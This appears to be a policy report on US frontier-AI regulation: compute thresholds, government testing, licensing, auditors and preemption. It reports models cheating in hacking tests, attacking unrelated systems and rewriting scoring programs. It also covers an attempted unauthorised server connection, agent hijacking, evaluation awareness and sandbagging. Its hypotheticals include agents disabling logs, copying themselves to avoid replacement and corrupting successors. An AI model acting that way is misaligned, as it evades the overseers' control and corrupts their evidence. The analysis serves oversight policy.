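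Misuse requires a less capable model than loss of control does, because a person can supply what the model lacks. A trained biologist may need help with only one difficult step, and a small specialised tool may be enough for that. The biologist can choose the target, correct the tool's mistakes and buy the equipment. The danger then depends on the person and the tool together, so the compute used to train the tool is a poor measure of it.

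Small models can still pose a risk of loss of control. In November 2026 Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds told the White House about a case from the Canadian company Cohere, in which a Chinese-developed Qwen model tried during testing to make an unauthorised connection to a server in China. *US senators warn White House that AI-enabled cyber threats are outpacing defences* (2026) does not explain the attempt. The model may have misbehaved unprompted, or someone may have planted the behaviour, which would be closer to misuse. Either way, testers caught it, and an attempted connection is far less serious than a system nobody can stop. But even a modest agent with access to a company's network can act outside its user's control, which counts as loss of control under the wide definition.

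The threshold also helps more against misuse than its critics allow, because it can give early warning. If frontier developers have to assess and disclose what their newest models can do, the government may learn about a dangerous ability some months before it appears in a model that anyone can download. It could use that time to warn DNA suppliers or fix vulnerable software. This only works if developers test for misuse as well as loss of control, and if government officials read the results.

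### Adding a test of company size

Several of the American texts combine the compute threshold with a second test, based on the developer's revenue or spending.

| Text | Model threshold (operations) | Company test for heavier duties |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | 10^26, or 10^23 for mainly biological data | None |
| SB 53 | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year |
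| Utah HB 286 (failed) | 10^26 | Revenue of at least $500 million a year |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | 10^26 | None |
| FRONTIER Act, "large" developer | 10^26 | Over 36 months, revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion |
| FRONTIER Act, "very large" developer | 10^26 | Over 36 months, revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion |

The figures for Utah come from Broadband Breakfast. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors also started with a threshold of $500 million in annual revenue in the June 2026 draft, which Broadband Breakfast describes in *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). By July they had switched to a combination of revenue and spending.

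The combined test is better for loss of control, because spending more closely reflects what a laboratory is building. A company that has spent $3 billion of its investors' money on AI and earns $30 million a year would fall below California's revenue line, but its $90 million over three years would make it a large developer under the federal bill. A retailer with billions in sales and one frontier model for its own warehouses might be above California's line but not count as a large developer under the federal bill.

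However, the federal bill requires both conditions. A company that had spent $20 billion and sold nothing would not count as large. It would still have to report critical safety incidents, but would not need a published safety framework, an annual audit or regular summaries of risks from internal use. Those summaries would be most useful from a company that keeps its most powerful system to itself. Congress could fix this by replacing "both" with "either" for the large tier, although that would also bring in companies with modest AI budgets.

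Revenue is also a poor guide to misuse risk. A developer that gives its model away may earn almost nothing from it, while criminals anywhere can use the copies. The revenue threshold mainly identifies which developers can afford lawyers and auditors. It is fair to consider this when deciding how much paperwork to require, but it has little to do with how dangerous a model is.

### After an attack with a small model

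Suppose a group uses a small open-weight model to help release a toxin, and 60 people die. Reporters discover that no frontier AI law covered the model. Newsom's 2024 argument would seem right, and legislators would want to change the law quickly.

Lawmakers might drop the threshold and regulate every model. This would cover the model used in the attack, along with student projects and spam filters, and the agency in charge would have far more developers than it could supervise. A more selective approach would test what models can do. The recent Executive Order 14409, for example, calls for classified benchmarks of cyber capability to decide which systems are "covered frontier models", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Such a test could in principle catch a small but dangerous model. But somebody has to know that the model exists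 and test it, and a benchmark for cyberattacks will not identify a model that is good at designing toxins.

Legislators might instead restrict open release. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* states the usual concerns in its title. The law could require developers to test a model for misuse before publishing its parameters. This would make some future attacks harder, but the law could not recall existing copies or easily bind developers abroad. It also would not cover a model that never leaves the company. If Congress replaced the threshold with a rule on open release, closed laboratories would have fewer duties after the attack than before it.

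The easiest response politically may be to punish users and leave the laboratories alone. Congress could make using AI to plan an attack a new crime, punishable by long prison sentences, and require companies that host models to identify their customers. Developers who disliked the existing rules could argue that those rules had failed to stop the attack. But neither the new crime nor the identity checks would address an AI agent that escapes during internal testing.

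A better amendment would keep the 10^26 threshold for the duties on training and internal use, and add a separate trigger for the kind of model used in the attack. Biden's order set a similar trigger of 10^23 for biological data. That number might now be too low or too high, so Congress would need to let officials raise or lower it. A university could manage a report to the government, but probably not a full outside audit of every small biological model.

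## Government testing of models before release

Officials can use a compute threshold to decide which models to examine, but they have to test a model to learn what it can do. In the United States, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a Hawley-Blumenthal bill of September 2025 that has not taken effect, would make this testing compulsory and include loss of control among the things to test for. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, which has taken effect, makes testing voluntary and concentrates on hacking.

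### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

The bill would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up a testing programme, which would run for seven years unless Congress renewed it. Every developer of an AI system trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to take part and give the department what it needed, which could include the system's code, training data and parameters.

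The U.S. Senate bill would bar anyone from deploying such a system without meeting these duties, with a fine of at least $1 million for each day of violation. The department would send the company a report on the risks and Congress a plan for permanent oversight, but it could not block a model because of its test results. A developer that took part in the tests could therefore release a model that did terribly. *Check Before Launch*, a paper from the think tank Third Way that argues for compulsory vetting, calls for giving the government the power to block such models.

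The tests would estimate how likely a system is to cause an "adverse AI incident". The bill's definition includes "a loss-of-control scenario", "scheming behavior", weaponisation by certain adversaries, threats to critical infrastructure, and serious damage to civil liberties, competition and labour markets. It also covers attempts at any of these.

A loss-of-control scenario can take any of seven forms. These include a system that "behaves contrary to its instruction or programming by human designers or operators", one that "pursues goals that are different from those intended", and one that "subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms". Scheming is "behavior by an AI system to deceive human designers or operators", for example by "hiding its true capabilities and objectives".

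Most of these forms require no harm. A customer-service chatbot that grants a refund against company policy has deviated from its operator's rules, which is enough to count as a loss-of-control scenario. That breadth suits a testing programme, because researchers want to record small deviations before they become large ones, but it would work badly in a law on emergency shutdowns.

The misuse part of the definition is narrower, because weaponisation counts only if the weapon would be in the hands of a foreign adversary, a foreign terrorist organisation or "another adversary of the United States Government". It might not cover an American who used a model to make a nerve agent and kill his business partners. The gap may be small, since the bill also calls for testers as skilled as "sophisticated malicious actors" to try to get past each model's safeguards. These testers would probably find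 most of the dangerous help a domestic criminal could get from the model.

The bill also applies before deployment. Its duty to participate in testing covers anyone "taking steps to initiate a training run", so the Energy Department could demand a model's parameters during training. But the bill doesn't set a date by which testing must start, so an understaffed programme might still wait until shortly before release. The ban on deployment, which carries the same daily fine, applies only when someone gets access "outside the custody of the developer", so a company could use an untested model internally without breaking it.

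The U.S. Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee the day it was introduced and had taken no further action by June 2026.

### Executive Order 14409

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) directs the National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies to create a classified process "to assess the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models". The head of the NSA then decides which models qualify as "covered frontier models". Trump signed the order on June 2, two months after Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had strong hacking abilities.

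A developer can ask whether a model still under development qualifies. It can also give the government access "for a period of up to 30 days" before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". These partners get the model early, partly so they can use it to protect critical infrastructure, so the 30 days may come well before the public release. This section of the order cannot be used to create any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

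If a benchmark that measures only hacking determines which models are covered, a model that can design toxins or that deceives its own developers would not be a covered frontier model unless it was also good at hacking.

A further section directs the Attorney General to prioritise cases against "anyone who utilizes AI to illegally access or damage a computer". Because this wording implies a human offender, prosecutors may have nobody to charge under it if an AI agent breaks into a network without being asked to.

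The order's defensive measures work better against both risks. The order directs the Treasury and other agencies to form a clearinghouse that finds software vulnerabilities and coordinates repairs. Once a hospital fixes a flaw in its server, neither a criminal nor an out-of-control AI agent can use it to break in.

The agencies finished the voluntary framework by early August. According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), officials went through it with invited companies but did not plan to publish it. It was still secret on October 13, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) noted that outsiders did not know which models it covered. The order does not require tests for loss of control, though the agencies may have added them.

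Some critics doubt that the scheme is voluntary. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* notes that ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners and said publicly that the government had requested this. The think tank opposes much of what the administration does, but its inference is reasonable, because a company that has watched a competitor lose access to its market will be reluctant to refuse a test. Such pressure may bring more models into testing, but a hacking benchmark would still measure only hacking.

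The framework may soon change. Trump has since created the Super Intelligence Force, a White House group with 120 days to make recommendations. According to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*, its work includes cybersecurity, biosecurity and a review of how AI companies report breaches.

| | Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Executive Order 14409 |
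|---|---|---|
| Participation | Compulsory, with daily fines | Voluntary |
| Lead agency | Energy Department | NSA for the benchmark; NSA, Treasury and the cyber-defence agency CISA for the framework |
| Models | Above 10^26 operations | Above a classified level of hacking ability |
| Subject of tests | Loss of control, scheming, weaponisation and other harms | Advanced cyber capabilities |
| Earliest stage | Training, if the department asks | Development, if the developer asks |
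| Power to block a model after a bad result | None | None |
| Status | In committee; lapses in January 2027 | In effect; framework unpublished as of October 2026 |

### Uplift tests

How much officials could learn from either scheme depends on the tests they run. An uplift test measures how much a model improves a person's ability to do something dangerous. Researchers give one group the model and a similar group only ordinary resources, then compare the results.

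The nonprofit Active Site ran such a trial in the summer of 2025 and published the results in February 2026. It randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. Participants attempted laboratory tasks that together resembled producing a virus from genetic material.

Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) and 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 percent) completed the core sequence of tasks. The AI group did better at some individual steps. For example, 69 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 percent of the other group, though this difference fell just short of statistical significance. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely. The 95 percent interval was 0.74 to 2.62, which is consistent with anything from a modest handicap to a large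 benefit.

This result is reassuring about novices using models from mid-2025, but it is weaker evidence about newer models or trained biologists. Only nine people finished, so the trial could easily have missed a real difference in completion. Uplift tests are still the most direct evidence available on misuse, because they measure what people manage to do with a model's help. A model that answers every written question about cell culture correctly may still not help someone who keeps contaminating the dishes.

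The trial has little bearing on loss of control, because its participants chose to do the work and the models only advised them. At most, it suggests that an AI agent would have trouble getting good results from inexperienced people it hired to do its laboratory work.

### Capability tests

A capability test measures what a model can do when someone tells it to try. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, runs one on a simulated company network. An AI agent has to complete a 32-step attack, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours for the attack.

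In April 2026 AISI reported that Mythos Preview, an early version of Anthropic's model, had completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had done so before. Mythos averaged 22 steps per attempt, while the next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

Such scores depend on how much processing the testers allow. In earlier AISI work, Opus 4.6 averaged just under 10 steps when limited to 10 million tokens per attempt, and got about 60 percent further when the limit was ten times as high. An official who tested only at the lower limit would have underestimated the model, and a patient criminal might use more tokens than that. The simulation was also easier than many real targets, because it had no human defenders and the agent faced no penalty for setting off alarms.

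The result matters for misuse because someone who had access to the model and could bypass its safeguards could delegate to it much of an attack on a weakly defended network. It also matters for loss of control, because an agent that set out to break into such a network would have a fair chance of succeeding. But AISI had told the model to attack, so the test doesn't show whether it would do so without being asked.

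### Propensity tests

A propensity test examines what a model tends to do without being asked. Testers give the model an ordinary goal, leave a forbidden shortcut available, and check whether the model takes it.

In July 2026 AISI published results on AI models cheating in hacking exercises. It counted an action as cheating if the action was "out of scope for the task or explicitly disallowed by the rules" and the model took it as a shortcut to its goal. CyberScoop reports that all the models tested, from Anthropic and OpenAI, cheated to some degree. Some searched the internet for answers. Others attacked unrelated systems or probed the testing software for the solution.

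Attacking an unrelated system is a more serious version of what the invoice agent did when it broke in with a leaked password. Both would be loss-of-control scenarios under the Hawley-Blumenthal definition. However, the models were already doing a hacking exercise, where attacking one more machine may be a smaller step than it would be for an agent doing the accounts.

In propensity tests, testers need to look closely at the steps the agent took. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher quoted in the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, gives the example of an agent that books a flight. A tester who checks only that the booking is correct can miss a serious mistake in the earlier steps.

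They also struggle with rare behaviour. Suppose an agent does something dangerous in one task out of 10,000. The chance that 1,000 test runs show nothing wrong is

(1 − 1/10,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.90.

An agent that does something dangerous once in every 10,000 tasks would pass a pre-release test of 1,000 tasks about nine times out of ten. If customers then gave it a million tasks a day, it would do the dangerous thing about 100 times a day. Testers can improve their odds by looking for the situations most likely to provoke the behaviour, but they have to guess what those situations are.

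A propensity test is of limited help in assessing the risk of misuse. It may show that a model refuses dangerous requests, but a criminal can look for wording that the testers didn't try.

### Where a mandate written for misuse stops short

A legislature worried about terrorists or hackers would probably ask for uplift and capability tests, which show what a malicious user could get from the model. Third Way argues for vetting to make sure that models "cannot be used to cause catastrophic harm". That wording describes harm caused by someone using the model, so an agency could follow it closely without ever testing what a model does unprompted.

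A second weakness is that testing before release can come too late. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants testing to start "before a model or system reaches the public" and continue after release. That is early enough to address misuse by customers, but not loss of control during internal use. Even if a test takes place 30 days before the first outside partner gets the model, the model could already have spent months working on the company's most sensitive systems.

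The order at least lets a developer approach the government about a model under development. But a company has the least reason to volunteer when it doesn't plan to sell the model, which is when an internal test would be most useful.

Models also need testing after release, because developers keep changing them and users connect them to new tools. Daniel Ho of Stanford, quoted by Biometric Update, says pre-deployment testing is "important, but it is not enough" and wants lawmakers to pair it with reports of harmful events.

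The hardest problem is that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. Some models have written in their reasoning that a situation looks artificial, and some behave better when they notice. Good behaviour in a test is then weak evidence about behaviour in real use, even if the testers did everything right.

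Evaluation awareness can distort tests for misuse too. A model might refuse a weapons question from an obvious tester but answer it for an ordinary user. Testers can partly correct for this by closely copying real users' requests, or by removing the safeguards and measuring the underlying ability. Tests for loss of control are harder to correct because the situations that matter most are hard to fake convincingly. For example, a model looking for a chance to copy its own parameters to an outside server may be able to detect whether the server is real.

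### The case that one capability test serves both

Supporters of the narrower approach reasonably reply that the abilities that make a model dangerous when a criminal uses it are largely those that would make it dangerous on its own. If a model can't break into a network even with weeks of help from expert testers, it probably can't do so alone. A government that can afford only one kind of test should therefore measure capabilities, since it will learn something about both risks.

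This argument holds well when a model clearly fails the test. If a model scores low on hacking, officials can rule out much of the harm from both misuse and loss of control without knowing anything about the model's goals. They also don't need to worry that testing missed rare behaviour, because a model that can't do something won't do it even once in 10,000 tasks.

The argument gets much weaker once models pass the hacking tests. After Mythos took over AISI's simulated network, further tests could measure how good newer models were at hacking, but not whether any of them would attack someone without being asked. The argument therefore helps least with the most capable models, which are the ones a testing law is mainly for.

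The capabilities that matter for misuse and for loss of control also overlap only partly. Skill at growing viruses is central to one kind of misuse but has little to do with whether an agent can escape from its developer. Conversely, an agent could do great damage by quietly corrupting its successor's training or hiding its reasoning from monitors. A criminal customer would have little use for these skills, so a list of capabilities written for misuse may omit them. Executive Order 14409 covers hacking, which is probably the best single choice for both risks, but it omits these other capabilities.

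Capability tests are reliable only if the model tries to do well. A model that deliberately did badly would look safe on every risk, including misuse. Testers therefore also need some evidence about the model's propensities before they can trust a low score. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill addresses this behavior by counting the hiding of "true capabilities" as scheming.

Misuse and loss of control also call for different responses to a bad test result. To reduce misuse, the developer can restrict who gets the model and filter their requests. If an agent might attack systems unprompted, the developer needs to limit its permissions and monitor its actions, starting with use by the developer's own staff. A capability score alone doesn't show which of these safeguards the developer has neglected.

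### CAISI's work and its limits

The American office with the most relevant experience is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department. Executive Order 14409 doesn't mention CAISI and only requires the lead agencies to consult the Commerce Secretary, acting through the director of NIST, CAISI's parent body. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* argues that Congress should define each agency's role in law and put CAISI in charge of evaluation. That would also make it easier to add tests unrelated to cyber defence.

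CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements, and in May 2026 it announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (NIST, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*, the agreements cover testing before and after release, and developers may supply versions with some or all safeguards removed. These versions are useful for testing capabilities, which refusals can hide, but less suitable for predicting how the released model will behave.

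Much of CAISI's published work concerns national security and misuse, but its researchers have also studied how AI agents cheat in tests, which is close to AISI's work on unsanctioned actions. CAISI built a tool that searches the records of its past tests for signs of cheating. NIST explains that agents are especially hard to test because they can write and run code, which gives them many unintended ways to reach a goal. CAISI's aim was to make test scores more reliable, not to measure loss of control. But an agent that rewrites the scoring program to get a better mark has acted outside its instructions, and a record of how often this happens is useful evidence about propensity.

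CAISI has also studied agent hijacking, in which an outsider hides instructions in an email or web page and an agent follows them instead of its user's. In September 2025 it reported that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents built on leading American models. Tests for hijacking cover both misuse and loss of control better than most tests do, because a human attacker misuses the agent and the user loses control of it.

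The public may not see much more of this research. The Associated Press reported in November that the office had stopped publishing it and had no permanent leader. The administration has also renamed the office the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Value the Markets' *Federal AI Testing Body Limits Public Findings Amid National Security Concerns* attributes the halt in publication to an instruction from the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. Keeping some results secret is defensible, since a detailed account of a model's hacking skills could help criminals. Findings about agents that cheat or exceed their instructions are usually less sensitive, and companies that use such agents need those findings.

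Money is another constraint. The Associated Press puts CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, while Third Way gives $15 million. Either sum is small for an office that might have to test every leading model for several kinds of danger. Two former officials also told the AP that the White House had asked CAISI staff to report to it informally. Critics fear this will let politics influence the findings, though others think it could bring the office more attention and funding.

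According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI's policy framework would strengthen CAISI and have it measure recursive self-improvement as well as evaluate frontier models. To measure recursive self-improvement, CAISI would need to know what AI agents are doing inside the company, how much of the research they direct, and how often staff have to stop them. CAISI could not get that information from a copy of the finished model delivered a month before launch.

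## Licences for developers and licensed auditors

A licensing law would let officials stop a model that did badly in its tests, which neither the Hawley-Blumenthal testing bill nor Executive Order 14409 would do. A developer could not train, use or release a model until the licensing agency agreed that the developer had met certain conditions.

A developer that only has a duty to report can go ahead unless someone stops it. Suppose a company finds that its agent sometimes switches off the logs that record its actions, and nobody can work out why. The company tells the government and carries on. Officials who want to intervene need a separate legal power, and they will probably have to explain what harm they expect. They may not be able to, because the agent might be hiding something or might only have learned that logging slows it down. If a licence requires reliable logs, officials can refuse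 it without knowing why the agent switches them off.

Making developers prove that a model is safe before they get a licence matters most for loss of control, because that danger may be harder to describe in advance than misuse, where officials can usually name the weapon they are worried about. But this requirement may also delay a harmless model for months because nobody can prove that it is harmless. A licence also protects only against the dangers that its conditions address.

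### The 2023 proposals

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked a Senate Judiciary subcommittee for a new agency that would license AI work above a certain level of capability and could revoke licences. He also wanted safety standards and independent audits. One of his examples of a dangerous capability was a model's ability to copy itself and escape, so the idea included loss of control early on.

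Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who led the subcommittee, published a short framework that September. Under it, an independent body would license companies that developed sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. Licensed companies would have to manage risks, test models before deployment, govern their data and report harmful incidents. The body could audit companies that applied for a licence.

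The framework had no closed list of catastrophes. An agency could have used the risk management heading to ask about AI agents escaping human control and about the use of AI to make nerve agents. It could also have ignored both and focused on facial recognition.

Licensing then lost support. In May 2025 Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. Hawley and Blumenthal left licensing out of the testing bill they introduced that September.

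### The Romney-Reed framework and its list of risks

In April 2024 Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King proposed a licence with a much narrower purpose. Their framework dealt with four "extreme risks": biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations that were general-purpose or intended for work in one of those fields.

Developers would have to notify the government when they started developing a frontier model and build in safeguards against the four risks. Before releasing the model, they would need a licence, whose terms would depend on how dangerous the model was. A low-risk model might be licensed for open release, while a more dangerous one might be licensed only for use by vetted customers. Reviewers would consider only whether the safeguards against these four risks were good enough.

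The senators, joined by Maggie Hassan, turned the framework into the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act in December 2024. An AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department would have examined frontier models before deployment. The framework did not list loss of control, and the sponsors did not add it when they presented the bill. They described the danger as foreign adversaries and other bad actors exploiting AI. The bill lapsed about two weeks later, when that Congress ended.

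A model might be poor at biology and chemistry but copy itself to an outside server whenever it learns that its developer plans to replace it. Reviewers applying the framework would find little to object to on weapons. If the model had to hack the server, they might stretch the cyber category to cover the copying. If it used a password that an engineer had left in a shared folder, they would probably have to grant the licence.

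Licensing doesn't make this result inevitable, since the same office could have refused the model if the senators had added one more risk to their list. Recent proposals list different risks, and some have the opposite gap. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, citing Politico, describes a draft that would let a judge suspend a model at the Commerce Department's request, but only if the risk came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. As described, the power would cover the model that copies itself, if the potential harm were large enough, but not a model that helps someone make nerve gas.

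Senator Maria Cantwell's framework of October 2026 would have NIST write standards for catastrophic risks and require audits before release. According to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*, her examples include loss of human control and agents that escape from secure test environments.

| Proposal | Biological | Chemical | Nuclear | Cyber | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
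| Romney-Reed framework | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Anthropic's draft, as reported | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Cantwell's framework | Yes | Yes | Not named | Yes | Yes |
| FRONTIER Act | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Registration, frameworks and audits in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act has the widest of these lists, but it would not make developers get permission. As introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, the bill forbids a large frontier developer to "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without a current disclosure statement and payment of a fee. The developer would have to renew the statement every year, but it contains only names, addresses, owners and contact details. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would run the scheme, has no stated power to reject a complete statement because the model is dangerous.

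With registration, the government would at least know who the developers are and whom to call in an emergency. A developer that failed to register would face a penalty of $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year. That is about 1 percent of the minimum average annual AI spending that makes a company a large developer under the bill. The Attorney General could also ask a court to order compliance, which would probably worry the company more than the penalty.

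The more demanding duty is to publish a frontier AI framework, which explains how the company assesses and limits catastrophic risk. The company must set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, check each model against them and use the results to decide whether to deploy it. It must also explain how it decides whether to use the model internally, which is important for preventing loss of control. The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements within 180 days of the bill becoming law and review them every year.

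A company must follow its framework, and each day of a violation could cost it up to $1 million. If the framework rules out internal use of any model that can disable its own monitoring, that promise becomes enforceable. But the company can change the framework, and it has 30 days after a material change to publish a justification. It could therefore relax a threshold, start using the model the next day and justify the change weeks later. The Under Secretary could close this gap by writing stricter minimum requirements.

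An outside auditor would check each year whether the company had followed its framework. The auditor would get access to staff, systems and unredacted records, and the company would publish a redacted report. These audits work equally well for misuse and loss of control if the framework covers both. If the company fully complied with a weak framework, the auditor would still have to report full compliance.

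### Licensed verification organisations

Someone therefore has to judge the framework itself. For very large developers, the bill assigns this to an independent verification organisation, a private assessor with a government licence. An applicant is refused a licence by default. It must show that it is independent of the AI industry, and the Under Secretary must find every element of its assessment plan adequate before granting the licence.

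The organisation would assess whether the developer's safeguards were good enough, and the bill expressly includes risks from internal use. Its staff could ask for records of what the developer's research agents did last month, interview the engineers who supervise them and inspect the systems that limit their access.

The organisation would report at least every six months, sending each report to the government and the developer at the same time. The developer would then have 14 days to describe how it was responding to any recommendations. The organisation would have another week to judge whether the response was adequate. If new information overturned an earlier favourable finding, the organisation would have to report that within seven days.

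An unfavourable report would not automatically stop the model. If the organisation found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary, who could issue an emergency order. For lesser risks, the bill requires the developer to respond to recommendations but does not clearly require it to adopt them. The Under Secretary must write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action", and a report's effect would depend largely on whether those rules bind developers or only the organisations that assess them.

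Existing developers would have a year to hire a licensed organisation, starting on the day the Under Secretary first licensed one that could take on a client. If Congress passed the bill in March 2027 and the Under Secretary issued the first such licence that December, assessments might not be compulsory until December 2028. They would never become compulsory if no applicant qualified for a licence.

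### Whether benefits outweigh catastrophic risk

The organisations would have to apply an unusual test. Safeguards are acceptable if they ensure that a model's "anticipated benefits" outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the probability and magnitude of both. The same test appeared in the June discussion draft, Office of Rep. Obernolte's *The Great American AI Act* (2026). The bill does not give a formula, but the natural reading is a comparison of expected values:

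probability of benefit × size of benefit > probability of catastrophe × size of catastrophe.

For misuse, an assessor can at least try to calculate whether a model's expected benefits exceed its expected harm. For example, a model might have expected benefits of $50 billion a year, and its main danger might be a biological attack that would do $500 billion of damage. The model would pass if the chance of a successful attack were below 10 percent a year. The assessor might estimate that 1,000 people a year would attempt one, that 1 in 100 would get past the safeguards, and that 1 in 1,000 of those would succeed with the model's help. The chance is then about 1 percent a year, so the expected harm is $5 billion a year and the model passes easily.

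These numbers are invented, and real estimates would be very uncertain. But an assessor could find some evidence for each: account records for the number of attempts, attacks by expert testers for the safeguards, and uplift tests for the chance of success.

The same calculation is hard to satisfy for loss of control. If everyone alive dies, and each life is valued at $10 million, roughly the figure American regulators use, the loss is about $80 quadrillion. A benefit of $50 billion outweighs that only if the probability is below about 1 in 1.6 million. No current test can measure such a small risk, because behaviour far more common than that could easily fail to appear in a thousand test runs.

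An assessor who puts the risk at 1 in 10 million would pass the model, and another who puts it at 1 in 100,000 would fail it. Neither could show that the other was wrong. A developer could reasonably complain that its legal position depended on the assessor's temperament, and could look for a more lenient assessor.

Comparing totals can also let a model pass without safeguards that are worth their cost. Suppose a model offers $200 billion in benefits and has an expected harm of $100 billion. Better containment would cost $1 billion and cut the expected harm to $10 billion. Any sensible company would want the containment, but the model passes the test without it. A very profitable model could also pass with a risk that would disqualify a less useful one.

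The test might be easier to apply than its wording suggests. The organisations may propose their own benchmarks and methods, so an organisation could require that no agent can edit its own logs, or that a person must approve every change to training code. An assessor can check such conditions without guessing the probability of extinction. However, the organisation would still have to argue that meeting them made the benefits outweigh the risk. Congress could avoid this difficulty by requiring such conditions directly.

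### Objections to licensing

Many critics expect licensing to protect the companies that already have licences. Altman's support for it in 2023 made smaller competitors suspicious, since OpenAI could afford lawyers and a start-up might not. A discretionary licence is especially risky because an eight-month wait for each decision hurts a newcomer with one product more than a company with ten. The FRONTIER Act reduces this problem by requiring registration and audits only for developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years, for whom an audit is a small expense. Congress could use the same threshold for a developer licence, though a deadline for decisions would be just as important.

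Weak agencies are a more serious problem. A licensing office with too few experts can approve applications quickly, which makes the licence worthless, or leave them unanswered, which bans new models by accident. Understaffing does less harm under a reporting law, because developers can keep working even if nobody reads their reports. The June draft would have given CAISI $100 million a year for three years, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. The FRONTIER Act authorises no such sum, and its fees would cover only the cost of registration.

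The bill would let private organisations do most of the technical work, but these auditors would depend on the companies they assess for income. If there were five very large developers and each auditor had one or two as clients, losing a client could ruin the auditor. Credit-rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, when the banks that sold mortgage securities paid for the ratings.

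The bill requires the Under Secretary to write conflict-of-interest rules for licensed verification organisations and allows the Under Secretary to revoke their licences. The Government Accountability Office would report every year on how independent these organisations were, and the annual auditor's fee may not depend on the result. But the bill also protects a licensed verification organisation from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless its wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. This protection removes a reason to be careful, though it may be necessary to get anyone to take the job, since a single claim could exceed everything the organisation owns. It would be safer for the government to choose the assessor and collect the fee from the developer.

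There is still no agreed standard for assessors to use in judging whether a frontier model is safe. The gap is wider for loss of control, because propensity tests are newer and a model may detect that it is being tested. In a letter to Senate leaders published in September, a group of advocacy organisations including Americans for Responsible Innovation called for the government to set binding standards itself (ARI, 2026). That would prevent companies from writing their own rules, but officials would face the same scientific uncertainty as everyone else.

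Opponents conclude that licensing is premature because the standard it needs doesn't exist yet. Supporters can answer that developers should therefore wait to build the model, which will persuade people who think loss of control could kill everyone. People who expect large benefits and modest risks will see waiting as a ban. A workable compromise is to base licences on conduct that inspectors can already check, such as limits on what agents can access, and to add tests of the model's behaviour as those tests improve.

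### Preemption and Trahan's rewrite

Debate in Congress has focused more on state law than on the benefit test. The June draft would have blocked state laws that specifically regulated the development of AI models for three years. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) lists two technology trade associations among the draft's supporters, and Public Citizen and the AFL-CIO, the trade union federation, among its critics. Rep. Erin Houchin, who backed the draft, warned of "a patchwork of fifty different state laws", MeriTalk reported. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, replied that restricting states in this way would be "a generational mistake".

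The July bill narrowed the block on state laws to transparency, auditing and incident reporting, but removed its expiry date. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect minors and enforce general laws. The bill's definition of auditing includes any requirement for "registration, accreditation, or other approval" before a company trains or releases a model, if the requirement relates to catastrophic risk. States therefore could not create this kind of licence, and the bill does not create one itself.

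In return, a state attorney general could opt in to receive developers' reports and sue companies that broke the federal law. But a state legislature that thought the federal law neglected loss of control could not add duties of its own on the blocked subjects.

Rep. Lori Trahan's planned rewrite would expand incident reporting and let states keep stricter laws, according to the Politico story that Lau and colleagues summarise.

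The rewrite's disclosure and audit duties on recursive self-improvement research could fill an important gap. An audit under the July bill would cover this research only as far as the company's framework did, whereas a direct duty would require the company to disclose it even if the framework barely mentioned it. These duties would do little against misuse, but they target the stage when a misaligned agent could corrupt its successor.

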